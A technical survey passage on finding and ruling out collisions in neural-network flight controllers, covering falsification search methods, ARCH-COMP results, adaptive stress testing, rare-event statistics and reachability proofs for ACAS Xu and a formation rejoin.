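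Continuous controllers are hard to verify with the available tools, even when the task doesn't include finding the smallest sensor error that causes a collision. *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (2025) studied a drone whose controller adjusts its output every half second. The tools could not handle the ideal property, which covered flights of unlimited length, so the study replaced it with two simpler tasks. One left out the drone's overall dynamics, and the other checked only whether the drone reaches a region around its target path within a fixed time. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024), which analyses a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft without any pause between decisions, also encountered problems that were difficult for the best verifiers.

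Other work addresses different questions. *Unifying Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Verification of DNN-Controlled Systems* (2024) assumes that sensor noise follows a known probability distribution, which suits natural errors better than an attacker's. *GUARDIAN* (Rober, Rose and How, 2026) uses a neural-network verifier during operation to bound where the vehicle could be if its observations have been tampered with. It then adjusts the command to keep the vehicle safe anywhere within those bounds.

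## Falsification: searching for a flight that breaks the specification

Krish and colleagues' tree search needs a finite list of commands and a deterministic simulator. Many controllers and simulators don't meet these conditions, but an engineer can still use *falsification*, which means searching for one flight that violates the specification without trying to prove anything about the others. Falsification needs only a simulator and a program that computes the specification margin, so it works with continuous commands, gusts and a manoeuvring lead, and doesn't require access to the network's weights.

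The search tries to make the margin as small as possible:

$$\min_{x_0\in X_0,\; z\in Z}\; m\big(\varphi,\ \text{flight}(x_0,z)\big)$$

Here $x_0$ is the starting state, $z$ is the full set of disturbances during the flight, $X_0$ and $Z$ are the limits on each, and $m$ is the margin. The search can stop at the first negative margin, even if it isn't the minimum.

The lead's turn rate over a 60-second flight is a curve, and no program can try every curve. Engineers usually divide the flight into blocks and hold each disturbance constant within a block. With 10-second blocks, the lead's turn rate becomes six numbers. Longer blocks leave fewer numbers to search, but they rule out flights in which the lead reverses its turn partway through a block, such as after four seconds.

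### The loop on a rejoin

1. Propose a starting state and disturbances within the limits.
2. Simulate the flight with the controller in the loop.
3. Score the flight by computing its margin.
4. Update the search, using the margin to decide what to propose next.
5. Stop if the margin is below zero or the budget of flights has run out. Otherwise, go back to the first step.

Search methods differ mainly in how they update the proposal. *Finding Safety Violations of AI-Enabled Control Systems through the Lens of Synthesized Proxy Programs* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses *simulated annealing*, which makes a small random change to the current proposal. If the margin falls, the program keeps the change. If the margin rises by $\Delta$, the program keeps the change with probability $e^{-\Delta/T}$, where the "temperature" $T$ usually shrinks during the search.

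In this invented search, the wingman always starts from the same place and the specification requires 150 feet of separation. The lead may turn at up to 3 degrees per second either way and changes its turn rate every 20 seconds. The wingman's reading of the lead's position may be off by a fixed distance of up to 50 feet. The temperature stays at 50 feet to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Flight | Lead's turn rate in each block (°/s) | Position error (ft) | Margin (ft) | Update |
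|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 1, 0 | 10 | 310 | random start |
| 2 | 0, 2, 0 | 10 | 255 | lower, keep |
| 3 | 0, 2, −1 | 10 | 280 | higher by 25, kept (61% chance) |
| 4 | 0, 2, −2 | 30 | 120 | lower, keep |
| 5 | 1, 2, −2 | 30 | 210 | higher by 90, dropped (83% chance) |
| 6 | 0, 3, −2 | 40 | 35 | lower, keep |
| 7 | 0, 3, −3 | 40 | −12 | violation, stop |

In flight 7, the aircraft came within 138 feet of each other. The lead turned as hard as it could one way and then the other, while the wingman's observation of the lead's position was off by 40 feet. This reversal in turn direction first appeared in flight 3, which a search that accepted only improvements would have rejected because it was worse than flight 2.

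### Ways to choose the next flight

*Random sampling* draws each flight independently and ignores the margins. To find a collision, it needs about a hundred flights on average if one in a hundred of the allowed disturbances leads to one, and about a million if one in a million does. A simple improvement is to try extreme values first. Ernst, Arcaini and colleagues (2021), in *ARCH-COMP 2021 Category Report*, describe how the tool Breach starts with up to 64 combinations of extremes, spreads further samples across the allowed range until it has run 100 in total, and then refines the most promising ones. For a rejoin, this would mean starting with the lead turning and braking at its limits.

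*Bayesian optimisation*, which Krish and colleagues used to pick starting states, uses its statistical model to find flights whose predicted margin is low or very uncertain. It needs relatively few simulations, so it suits simulators that take minutes or hours per flight. It works poorly with dozens of inputs, because the model then needs too many flights to become accurate. Sudden jumps in the margin, like those in the ACAS Xu tests, also cause problems. The Part-X method reduces the problem with jumps by dividing the search space into regions and fitting a separate model in each.

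The *cross-entropy method* draws a batch of flights from a probability distribution, keeps the 10% with the lowest margins, fits a new distribution to those, and repeats. If the first batch has turn rates centred on zero and its most dangerous flights turn left at around 2 degrees per second, the next batch will centre on left turns. But if hard left and hard right turns are equally dangerous, their average is straight flight, which may be the safest of all. A single bell curve can't represent two separate dangerous regions, and after a few rounds it often settles on one and stops sampling the other.

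*Evolutionary search* keeps a population of flights, discards those with high margins and creates new ones by altering and combining the rest. A widely used version, CMA-ES, also learns which inputs to change together, such as a harder turn and a larger position error. It works well with rough margins but needs many simulations, and it can get stuck near a near miss that no small change turns into a collision. Like every other method that relies on margins, it also fails when they are flat. If the wingman stays 500 feet away in every flight in the population, nothing indicates which change would bring it closer.

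In *reinforcement learning*, the searcher is a policy that picks each disturbance based on the flight so far. In *Automatic Testing With Reusable Adversarial Agents*, Qin, Aréchiga and colleagues (2019) show the advantage with a pursuit on a grid. A pursuer traps its target in the top left corner by moving up three squares and left two. The same five moves fail if the target is already in that corner and the pursuer starts at the bottom right, but a policy that reacts to the target's position can still succeed. However, such a policy may need a lot of training, particularly when its only reward is a margin at the end of the flight.

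### The ARCH competition

Falsification tools compete every year at ARCH, a workshop on applied verification. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) compared eight tools. Each tool tried to falsify a requirement ten times, with at most 1,500 simulations per try. The benchmarks include cars, a pacemaker, an F-16 and two systems with neural-network controllers.

The table shows results for two requirements on cars with conventional controllers. In the first, a car has to stay below a speed of 120 for 20 seconds. In the second, which is the closest the competition comes to formation flight, five cars follow one another and every gap has to stay above 7.5 for 50 seconds. Each entry gives the number of successful tries and the average number of simulations in those tries.

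| Search method | Speed limit | Gaps between five cars |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 0 of 10 | 6 of 10, 397 |
| Bayesian optimisation (ConBO-LS) | 5 of 10, 1,132 | 10 of 10, 244 |
| Evolutionary search (ForeSee) | 8 of 10, 473 | 10 of 10, 102 |
| Reinforcement learning (CRLFal) | 10 of 10, 31 | 10 of 10, 40 |
| Language model (GLLMPro) | 10 of 10, 1 | not reported |

Reinforcement learning did very well here, probably partly because CRLFal's reward measures at every step how much the current behaviour contributes to a violation. ConBO-LS was at a disadvantage because it had to share its 1,500 simulations among all the requirements for a given model. GLLMPro uses OpenAI's GPT-5 to propose inputs based on the names of the signals. It broke the speed limit on its first simulation every time, presumably because GPT-5 proposed pressing the throttle and not the brake. Random sampling was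 enough for other requirements, including one about gear changes that it violated after an average of 1.5 simulations. Khandait and colleagues declined to name a winner.

The F-16 benchmark tests a system that pulls the aircraft out of a dive before it hits the ground. The aircraft starts rolled by 36 to 51 degrees with its nose 63 to 72 degrees below the horizon, and it must stay above the ground for 15 seconds. The controller follows a fixed set of rules and contains no neural network. The search varies only the starting roll, pitch and yaw, and there are no disturbances during the flight. The main results table has four entries for this benchmark. In each entry, the search found a crash in all ten tries, and the average number of simulations needed ranged from 46 to 389 across the entries.

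Part-X, which the competition evaluated separately, found no crash in ten tries. It estimates what share of the search space leads to a violation, and its upper bound on that share for the F-16 was zero. Either the dangerous region is extremely small or Part-X missed it. In 2021, when the cap was 300 simulations, four tools made 50 tries each and found a crash in 0, 0, 1 and 7 tries. A fifth tool, which started from extreme values, needed only 69 simulations to find a crash.

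One of the neural-network controllers regulates a steam condenser and must keep the pressure within a narrow band. In 2021, with free choice of the input's shape, three tools falsified this requirement in at least 48 of 50 tries. The fastest, zlscheck, needed about two simulations on average. In 2026, none of the tools that attempted it found a violation, even with five times the budget. zlscheck computes how the margin changes with each input and follows that gradient. It can do this because its developers rewrote the model in their own programming language. An engineer could do the same for a rejoin with continuous commands, since the Dubins equations and the network both have gradients. This would be harder with the sixteen-command controller, whose gradient is usually zero.

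A reported counterexample can also be wrong. When Ernst and colleagues re-ran the tools' counterexamples in 2021, they found configuration errors and numerical discrepancies. They had to allow some tolerance, so they accepted a claimed violation of the 120 speed limit even if the replay fell short of it by up to 1.2. One tool samples signals only at intervals, and some of its violations disappeared in the full simulation. A rejoin with a reported margin of −12 feet therefore needs a replay with short time steps before anyone relies on the result. The competition's checker doesn't yet support the F-16 model, so the F-16 crashes have not been checked this way.

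### Searching on a stand-in for the network

Shi and colleagues found that running the neural network can take up most of the search time. In a simulated car that follows a road, the network accounted for 79% of the time and the simulation of the car for only 14%. Their tool, Synthify, replaces the network during the search with a much simpler formula. For the car it is

$$\text{steering} = 0.207\,\eta - 0.313\,d - 0.272$$

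where $\eta$ is the car's angle to the road and $d$ its distance from the centreline. Synthify fits the three numbers by repeatedly making small random changes to them and moving towards those that bring the formula's output closer to the network's. It then runs simulated annealing with the formula in control. Whenever it finds a violation, it replays the same flight or drive with the real network. If the network stays safe, Synthify adjusts the formula to imitate the network better in that situation and continues.

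Shi and colleagues tested Synthify on eight controllers trained by reinforcement learning and compared it with PSY-TaLiRo, an established falsification tool that ran simulated annealing on the real network. The table gives the share of 50 tries that found a violation. It also gives *coverage*, the share of individual requirements violated at least once.

| System | PSY-TaLiRo success | Synthify success | PSY-TaLiRo coverage | Synthify coverage |
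|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | 99.0% | 100% | 75.0% | 100% |
| Four-car platoon | 42.0% | 100% | 7.1% | 76.4% |
| Eight-car platoon | 0% | 100% | 0% | 81.0% |
| Average of all eight | 54.5% | 100% | 35.3% | 83.9% |

On the five systems where both tools found violations, Synthify also found them faster, taking 2.6 seconds on average against 33.2 for PSY-TaLiRo. Most of that difference comes from the four-car platoon, where Synthify took 1.0 seconds and PSY-TaLiRo took 129.2. On the other four systems, Synthify was between 2 and 5.5 times as fast.

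Synthify's 100% success rate applies only to controllers already known to fail. Shi and colleagues started from a published set of 15 controllers and left out the seven that had never violated their specifications in earlier experiments. Without the stand-in formula, Synthify's success rate fell to 51.7%, so the formula seems to do more than save time. Perhaps a cruder controller fails more readily and leads the search to the network's weak spots.

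Synthify should suit the rejoin benchmark, whose network is about the same size as the ones in these tests and whose equations of motion take almost no time to compute. It would help less with a detailed flight simulator, where the network accounts for a small part of the computing time. ARIsTEO, another tool in the competition, is built for models that take hours to simulate, and it replaces the whole system with a surrogate model.

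The competition has no benchmark for formation flight. Shi and colleagues don't cover it either, and their closest example is the platoons, in which cars must keep a safe distance from one another.

### When one requirement hides another

PSY-TaLiRo's coverage is low because a search tends to find the easiest violation repeatedly. A specification that joins several requirements with "and" is violated as soon as one of them fails. If a wingman often arrives late, a search on the combined rejoin specification will keep reporting late arrivals and may never find a collision.

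Combining requirements measured in different units can also hide one of them. Suppose the wingman has to keep 150 feet of separation and turn at less than 5 degrees per second. The combined margin is the smaller of the two.

| Flight | Separation margin (ft) | Turn-rate margin (°/s) | Combined margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 40 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Flight B is much closer to a collision than flight A, but the search gives them the same score. The score for requirements joined by "and" is the smallest of their margins, so a requirement measured in small numbers usually sets it. Here, the separation affects the score only in the last two feet.

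When a requirement uses "or" or "if", its margin is the larger of two numbers, so a quantity with large values can mask one with small values. One requirement in the competition is that if a car's engine stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute for 30 seconds, its speed must stay below 35 for the first 4 seconds. If the engine reaches 4,000, the margin is 1,000 whatever the car's speed, so it gives the search no information about speed until the engine slows down.

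Dividing each margin by its typical range makes it harder for one margin to hide another. ForeSee avoids comparing margins by working on one part of the formula at a time, using a tree search to decide which part to try. Synthify picks a single requirement for each search. It usually picks at random, and otherwise picks the requirement that has come closest to failing. Without this step, its coverage fell from 83.9% to 46.0%, although it still found a violation in every try. For a rejoin with only two requirements, the simplest solution is to run a separate search for each.

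### What the search may use

The search needs limits on what the lead may do, or it will find collisions that no controller could prevent. An engineer can enforce a simple limit, such as a maximum turn rate, by never letting the search propose anything beyond it. Limits that involve time are easier to write in signal temporal logic. For example, with $\omega$ for the lead's turn rate in degrees per second,

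$$\varphi_{\text{lead}}=\Box_{[0,60]}\big(|\omega|\le 3\big)\ \wedge\ \Box_{[0,50]}\big(|\omega|>2\ \rightarrow\ \Diamond_{[0,10]}\,|\omega|\le 0.5\big)$$

allows the lead to turn at up to 3 degrees per second, but requires it to be flying almost straight at some point in the ten seconds after any moment of hard turning.

Qin and colleagues (2023) rank such constraints by priority and build them into the reward of a searcher trained by reinforcement learning. If the lead obeys every constraint, the searcher's reward at the end of the flight is the wingman's margin with its sign reversed, so a collision gives the highest reward. If the lead breaks a constraint, the searcher is penalised for that constraint and for every lower-priority one, even those the lead obeyed. The searcher therefore can't increase its reward by breaking an important rule to keep several minor ones. In a rejoin, the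 lead's physical limits would rank highest, above customs such as not turning towards a wingman without warning.

If the only limit on sensor error is 50 feet at each step, the search can place the lead 50 feet too far left at one moment and 50 feet too far right at the next. Natural errors rarely change this fast, but a spoofer's might, so it makes sense to run one search that limits how fast the error can change and another that doesn't. In both searches, an error in the lead's position should also move the rejoin region.

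The competition asks entrants to choose "reasonable" inputs without using outside knowledge of the solution. This keeps the comparison fair, but an engineer checking a real wingman has no reason to avoid such knowledge. One entrant, ATheNA, lets engineers add hints about where failures may lie. For the F-16, its developers steered the search towards more roll and a steeper dive. A pilot could give similar hints for a rejoin.

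### Looking for the most likely failure

Instead of drawing a sharp line between allowed and forbidden disturbances, *adaptive stress testing* looks for the most probable sequence of disturbances that ends in a failure. The searcher's reward, as Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues give it in *Differential Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, is

$$r=\begin{cases}R_E & \text{if the flight ends in a failure}\\ -d & \text{if it ends without one}\\ \log p & \text{at each earlier step}\end{cases}$$

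Here $R_E$ is a bonus, $d$ is the miss distance (how far the flight was from failing), and $p$ is the probability of what happened at that step. The sum of the logarithms is the logarithm of the product of the probabilities, so among flights that fail, the one with the highest total is the most likely.

The bonus $R_E$ has to be large enough that a collision scores higher than a more likely near miss. Suppose one flight misses a collision by 20 feet and its log probabilities add up to −50. Subtracting the miss distance gives a total of −70. Another flight ends in a collision, but its log probabilities add up to −90. If $R_E$ is zero, the near miss scores higher, but if $R_E$ is 100, the collision does, with a total of 10.

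The most likely failure may differ from the one with the smallest errors. Assume sensor errors follow a bell curve and are independent from step to step. An error of $k$ standard deviations then adds $-k^2/2$ to the log probability, apart from a constant. Suppose either one error of four standard deviations or thirty errors of one standard deviation would cause a collision. The single error adds −8 and the thirty add −15, so the single error is about 1,100 times as likely ($e^7$). Krish and colleagues' search for the noise threshold would choose the thirty small errors, because it compares only the largest error in each flight.

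This ranking depends on the simulator's model of the noise. If a miscalibrated sensor can be off by one standard deviation for a whole flight, the thirty errors are a single event and may be the more likely cause. The method is also of little use for assessing a deliberate attacker, who doesn't choose errors according to their natural probability.

Lee and colleagues applied the method to a prototype of ACAS X, which the US Federal Aviation Administration is developing to replace TCAS. TCAS tells airline pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close. A failure is a *near mid-air collision*, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. These events are so rare that random simulation finds them very inefficiently.

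The searcher controls the disturbances indirectly, by choosing the number, or *seed*, that starts the simulator's random number generator at each step. The simulator then returns the probability, the miss distance and whether a failure has occurred. Replaying the same seeds recreates the same encounter, so the search can return to a promising moment and try a different continuation, even when the simulator's internal state is hidden. The search is a form of Monte Carlo tree search, which spends more of its simulations on branches that have scored well.

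An earlier study had used adaptive stress testing to find near mid-air collisions that the ACAS X prototype failed to prevent. Lee and colleagues wanted cases in which ACAS X fails and TCAS does not, since these matter most when one system is to replace the other. They ran a simulator of each system with the same seeds and rewarded the searcher for a failure with ACAS X and a safe outcome with TCAS. The search found such encounters, but they don't show that ACAS X is less safe overall, because the search ignored cases in which only TCAS fails.

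The same approach would be useful whenever engineers retrain a wingman's network, because it could find flights in which the new version collides and the old one doesn't. It would also filter out many hopeless starting positions, from which both versions would collide. The filter is imperfect because the same seed can produce different disturbances in the two simulators once the two versions issue different commands, so the old version may avoid a collision partly by luck.

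### Looking for the smallest deviation

Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Tolerance of Reinforcement Learning Controllers Against Deviations in Cyber Physical Systems*, rank failures by how far conditions have to depart from those the designer expected. A deviation $\delta$ is a set of changed parameters, such as a vehicle that responds more strongly to steering than its simulator did. The controller tolerates $\delta$ if no flight under those conditions violates the specification. *Tolerance falsification* looks for a deviation that the controller doesn't tolerate, preferably the smallest:

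$$\min_\delta\ \lVert\delta-\delta_0\rVert \quad\text{subject to}\quad \min_{\text{flights under }\delta} m(\varphi)<0$$

where $\delta_0$ stands for the expected conditions. Small deviations are more likely to occur in practice, and an engineer would want to fix those first.

An ordinary falsification tool can search for the smallest deviation that violates the specification by minimising the sum of the deviation's size and the margin, but a severe violation can outweigh a large deviation in that sum. A deviation of 0.1 that barely violates the specification, with a margin of −0.01, scores 0.09. A deviation of 0.3 with a margin of −0.5 scores −0.2, so the tool selects it although it is three times as large. Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues therefore use two layers. The upper layer proposes a deviation, and the lower layer runs a complete falsification search under it and returns the lowest margin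 it finds.

The comparison of the two approaches covered six simulated systems with learned controllers, with three runs each and about 10,000 simulations per run. The table shows the smallest deviation that violated the specification, scaled to the range of the parameters. For the last column, the upper layer also used the similarity between the worst flight under the deviation and the worst flight under expected conditions.

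| System | One layer | Two layers | Two layers with similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 0.300 | 0.285 | 0.256 |
| Lunar lander | none found | 0.026 | 0.020 |
| Car on a circle | 0.143 | 0.102 | 0.068 |
| Car between boundaries | 0.191 | 0.161 | 0.156 |
| Cruise control | not possible | 0.110 | 0.138 |
| Water tank | 0.299 | 0.296 | 0.319 |

The lunar lander results give the clearest reason to use a two-layer search. A deviation of 0.02 was enough to make the lander fail, but the one-layer search found no violation. The differences for the water tank come from only three runs and are small enough to be due to chance.

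None of the six systems flies in formation, but tolerance falsification could help find the smallest fixed position offset that makes the wingman collide. For the same starting point, that offset can't be below Krish and colleagues' threshold of about 72 feet. If an engineer made the offset a parameter and found a collision at, say, 120 feet, the smallest harmful offset for that network and starting point would lie between 72 and 120 feet. More searching could lower the 120-foot figure, but raising the 72-foot figure would require a proof.

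## What it shows when no violation is found

If a falsification search uses all its allotted simulations without finding a collision, the controller may be safe, or the search may have missed the dangerous flights, as Part-X did on the F-16. The engineer may also have divided the disturbances into blocks in a way that excluded those flights from the search.

An engineer can roughly judge a search by running it on a controller with a known fault, such as an early version of the network that sometimes hits the lead aircraft. If the search usually finds that fault within the budget, an empty result on the final version is stronger evidence that the controller meets its specification. The empty result still doesn't quantify the risk, though, and any fault left in the final version is probably harder to find because engineers have already removed the easy ones.

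### Counting safe flights

Random testing does give a number. Suppose each flight ends in a collision with an unknown probability $p$, and the engineer draws $n$ independent flights at random from the conditions in which the aircraft will operate. All of them are safe with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% limit is the value of $p$ at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}=\frac{2.996}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

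The middle step uses $\ln(1-p)\approx -p$, which is accurate when $p$ is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. If the true rate were higher than $3/n$, fewer than one in twenty series of $n$ tests would find no violation.

Controller B from the earlier example flew 1,000 times without a collision, so its collision rate is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. Controller A collided once in 1,000 flights, so its rate is below about 0.47% at the same confidence. A thousand flights each are too few to show that B collides less often than A.

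The failure rates allowed in aviation are far smaller. The limits usually quoted for large civil aeroplanes are about $10^{-5}$ failures per flight hour if the consequences are "major", $10^{-7}$ if they are "hazardous" and $10^{-9}$ if they are "catastrophic", as a mid-air collision would be. A military wingman may have to meet different limits, but these give a sense of scale. The table assumes one rejoin per flight hour, lasting one minute.

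| Severity | Limit per flight hour | Collision-free rejoins needed | Time spent on them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | $10^{-5}$ | 300,000 | 7 months |
| Hazardous | $10^{-7}$ | 30 million | 57 years |
| Catastrophic | $10^{-9}$ | 3 billion | 5,700 years |

The count also starts again whenever engineers retrain the network. Real flights can't reach the count in the last row, but simulation might. A simulator that runs 1,000 times faster than real time on each of 1,000 processors would simulate three billion rejoins in about 50 hours. However, it would have to reproduce, at the right frequency, sensor faults and odd manoeuvres that occur once in a hundred million flights, and whether it does so is hard to check.

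A low failure rate also doesn't mean that failures are impossible. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) simulated the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks in batches of 1.5 million random encounters. When the aircraft started at different altitudes, a batch contained 0.07 near mid-air collisions on average, so more than nine batches in ten would contain none. Applying the rule of three to a batch with no near mid-air collisions would put the rate below two in a million, which is correct because the measured rate was about one in 20 million. Yet these networks can steer an aircraft into a collision, and Bak and Tran used another method to find such cases in under a minute.

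### Why adversarial flights don't count

An engineer whose falsification search ran 1,500 flights without a violation can't put $n=1{,}500$ into the formula, because the search did not draw those flights from normal operating conditions and chose each one based on earlier flights. The result isn't necessarily conservative either, even though the search's flights are often harder than average. A search that gets stuck near one near miss may fly 1,400 slight variations of it, which provide little evidence about the rest of the conditions.

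*Importance sampling* makes it possible to favour dangerous flights and still estimate the real rate. The engineer draws flights from a test distribution in which danger is common, then gives each failure a weight that corrects for this:

$$\hat P=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1[\text{flight } i \text{ fails}]\;\frac{p_{\text{real}}(z_i)}{p_{\text{test}}(z_i)}$$

Here $z_i$ stands for the starting state and disturbances of flight $i$, and the fraction compares how likely they are in reality with how likely they are in the test.

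In an invented example, the lead aircraft turns hard on one flight in 1,000. One in 100 of those flights ends in a collision and no other flight does, so the true collision rate is one in 100,000. An engineer who simulates 10,000 ordinary flights will probably see no collision. If the lead instead turns hard on half of the 10,000 flights, about 50 end in a collision. Hard turns are 500 times more common in this simulation than in ordinary flight, so each collision is given a weight of $0.001/0.5=0.002$. With 50 collisions, the estimated rate is $50\times0.002/10{,}000=10^{-5}$, which equals the true rate.

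The correction works only if the engineer knows the real distribution and the test distribution can produce every kind of failure that could really happen. If sudden braking by the lead is also dangerous but never occurs in the test, the estimate omits those collisions and the engineer gets no warning. If braking occurs in the test but far too rarely, a single such collision gets a very large weight and shifts the estimate sharply. The correction cannot be used for a spoofer's attacks, because they have no real distribution.

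A falsification search can help choose the test distribution. The cross-entropy method, for example, ends with a distribution concentrated on dangerous flights. The engineer can fix that distribution, draw new flights from it and weight them. The survey *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) cites work that uses the cross-entropy method to estimate the risk of aircraft collisions.

### A proof about one decision

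No number of safe flights rules out a collision, but a neural-network verifier, like the one in the search for the noise threshold, can prove that a network never gives a bad output for a stated set of inputs. The engineer writes a condition $P$ on the input and a condition $Q$ on the output, and the verifier looks for an input $x$ that meets $P$ but makes the network's output violate $Q$. If it proves that no such input exists, the output meets $Q$ for every input that meets $P$, even when there are infinitely many.

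Such checks are now routine for small networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes 186 of them on the 45 ACAS Xu networks. The original checks took between seconds and days, and some never finished. The competition allows 116 seconds for each. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) reports many times under 20 seconds, and the fastest tools often needed only one to three seconds.

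One of these properties requires the network to command a turn whenever the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. A network that alternated between left and right turns every second would satisfy this property, but the aircraft would fly almost straight and collide with the other one.

The same can happen in a rejoin. Suppose a verifier proves that the network always commands full deceleration when the lead is less than 300 feet ahead and the wingman is closing. The wingman can still break the 150-foot limit while every command satisfies this property, because the deceleration may begin too late. If it reaches 300 feet closing at 100 feet per second and can slow by 10 feet per second each second, it breaks the limit 1.6 seconds later, still closing at 84 feet per second.

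*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) gives proven upper and lower bounds on the probability that an ACAS Xu network violates a property on a random input. These bounds are useful when a property fails for a few inputs and an engineer needs to know how many, but they too apply to only one decision at a time.

### Carrying a whole set of flights forward

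To prove that a flight is safe, an engineer has to include the aircraft's motion. *Reachability analysis* does this for many flights at once. It starts from a set of states $X$, such as every position in a 100-foot square combined with every speed from 290 to 310 feet per second. Then it works out every state that the aircraft could be in one step later:

$$R(X)=\{\,h(x,\,g(f(x))) : x\in X\,\}\ \subseteq\ \overline{R}(X)$$

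The exact set $R(X)$ usually has a complicated shape, so the program replaces it with a simpler shape $\overline R(X)$ that contains it, called an over-approximation. It repeats the calculation from that shape for each step of the flight. If none of the resulting sets contains a state with less than 150 feet of separation, every flight from $X$ is safe. If one does, there may be a real collision, or the set may only include unsafe states that no flight from $X$ reaches, so the program has to report "unknown".

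These shapes tend to grow even when the controller is good. Suppose a wingman is up to 100 feet to the left or right of its proper place, and the controller removes a tenth of the error at each step. After ten steps, the true error is at most 35 feet. But a simple tool stores only two ranges, −100 to 100 feet for the error and −10 to 10 feet for the correction, with no record of which correction goes with which error. Its range must therefore include a wingman that is 100 feet too far left and moves another 10 feet left, so it widens to 110 feet either side after one step and 259 after ten.

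Turning also makes the computed boxes grow. A fixed square of airspace appears to rotate when seen from a lead aircraft turning at 3 degrees per second. If a tool rotates its previous box every second and encloses the result in a new upright box, each box is about 5% wider than the last. After a minute, a box that started 100 feet wide is nearly 2,000 feet wide, although the original square is still 100 feet wide.

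Better tools use shapes that can tilt and that partly track how the command depends on the position. They can also split the starting set into small pieces and analyse each separately, which gives tighter results but takes longer. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) also describes a choice between "concrete" analysis, which advances one step at a time, and "symbolic" analysis, which treats several steps as a single calculation. Symbolic analysis preserves more of the links between steps, but the calculation gets larger with each step it includes.

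### ACAS Xu: ten proofs and a refutation

In *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air to Air Collision Avoidance*, Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues applied reachability analysis to ten encounters between two aircraft at the same altitude. In nine, the aircraft flew in roughly the same direction, as in a rejoin, but started at least 43,736 feet apart. The networks steered one aircraft while the other flew straight, and neither changed speed. In each encounter, the steered aircraft could start anywhere in a 10,000-by-400-foot area.

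Two tools, NNV and nnenum, each proved all ten encounters safe. NNV averaged 39 hours per encounter and nnenum averaged 172 seconds. Part of nnenum's speed comes from replacing the equations of motion with local linear approximations that it obtains by simulation, so NNV's analysis of the full equations is probably the stronger evidence.

Manzanas Lopez and colleagues estimated that they could have simulated 0.13 flights per square foot of the starting area, or about 520,000 flights, in the time nnenum took to run. If all of those flights had been safe, the rule of three would have put the collision rate below about six in a million. nnenum's proof took the same computing time and rules out a collision from anywhere in the area.

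Bak and Tran tried to cover the system's whole operating range, including all 45 networks and speeds of up to 1,200 feet per second for both aircraft. To make the task easier, they rounded the state to a grid before the network received it. The network then has a finite number of possible inputs, and a program can run it on each one. They started from every possible collision and worked backwards, second by second, to see whether any path led back to a normal starting state. If one did, they replayed it with the original controller, and if that flight was safe, they tried again with a finer grid.

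The proof failed quickly because the original networks do cause collisions. In one case, the aircraft was already moving away from the other's path when the system turned it back toward a collision. This happened even though the sensors were perfect, the aircraft followed every command instantly, and the other aircraft only flew straight.

Bak and Tran got a proof when they restricted the steered aircraft to speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took about 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors. Just below that range, at 964 feet per second, they found another real collision.

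The proof applies to the rounded controller, so an operator who wants the guarantee has to fly that version. Bak and Tran checked for collisions only once per second. At these speeds, two aircraft meeting head-on can cross the full 1,000-foot width of the danger zone between checks. They describe how to extend the method to continuous time, but did not do so here.

### Current results, and the docking task

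The ARCH workshop also runs a competition for proving properties of neural-network controllers in closed loop. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compares four tools on 12 benchmarks, five of them from aerospace.

| Benchmark | Requirement | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical collision avoidance | Avoid a near mid-air collision for 10 seconds | Some cases proved safe, others unsafe, all in under half a second |
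| Airplane | Stay within limits on sideways position and attitude for 2 seconds | Three tools found a violation in 2 to 7 seconds |
| Attitude control | Avoid a set of unsafe states for 3 seconds | Three tools proved it in 3 to 7 seconds |
| Quadrotor | Settle at a target altitude within 5 seconds | CORA proved it in 33 seconds, CROWN-Reach in 58 minutes; JuliaReach could not |
| Spacecraft docking | Obey a speed limit for 40 seconds | Unsolved |

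The networks are small, with at most about a thousand neurons, and the flights are short. Docking is the benchmark closest to the rejoin. It comes from the same family of tasks, and its network also has two hidden layers of 256 neurons. The spacecraft may fly faster when it is farther from its target:

$$\text{speed}\ \le\ 0.2+0.002054\,d$$

with speed in metres per second and distance $d$ in metres. Simulated flights obeyed the limit, but CORA's over-approximation "explodes over time". Sasaki and colleagues blame the nonlinear speed limit.

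The starting set probably makes the property even harder to prove. At its nearest corner, 99 metres from the target, the spacecraft can start at 0.396 metres per second, where the limit is 0.403. With a margin of less than 2%, almost any over-approximation will cross the limit. JuliaReach did prove the property when its developers halved the range of starting velocities, which leaves a margin of about half the limit at the same corner.

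Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, avoided long chains of growing sets. They trained a second neural network, $V$, that gives every state a number and meets three conditions:

$$V\le\beta \text{ at every start},\qquad V\ge\alpha>\beta \text{ at every unsafe state},$$
$$V(x)-V(x')\ge\epsilon>0 \text{ whenever } V(x)\le\beta \text{ and } x \text{ is not yet at the goal}$$

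where $x'$ is the state one step after $x$. Every flight starts at or below $\beta$, and $V$ falls at each step, so it can never climb to the unsafe level $\alpha$. It also can't fall forever, because a network's output has a lowest value, so the spacecraft must eventually reach the goal. A verifier only has to check single steps, yet the conclusion covers flights of any length.

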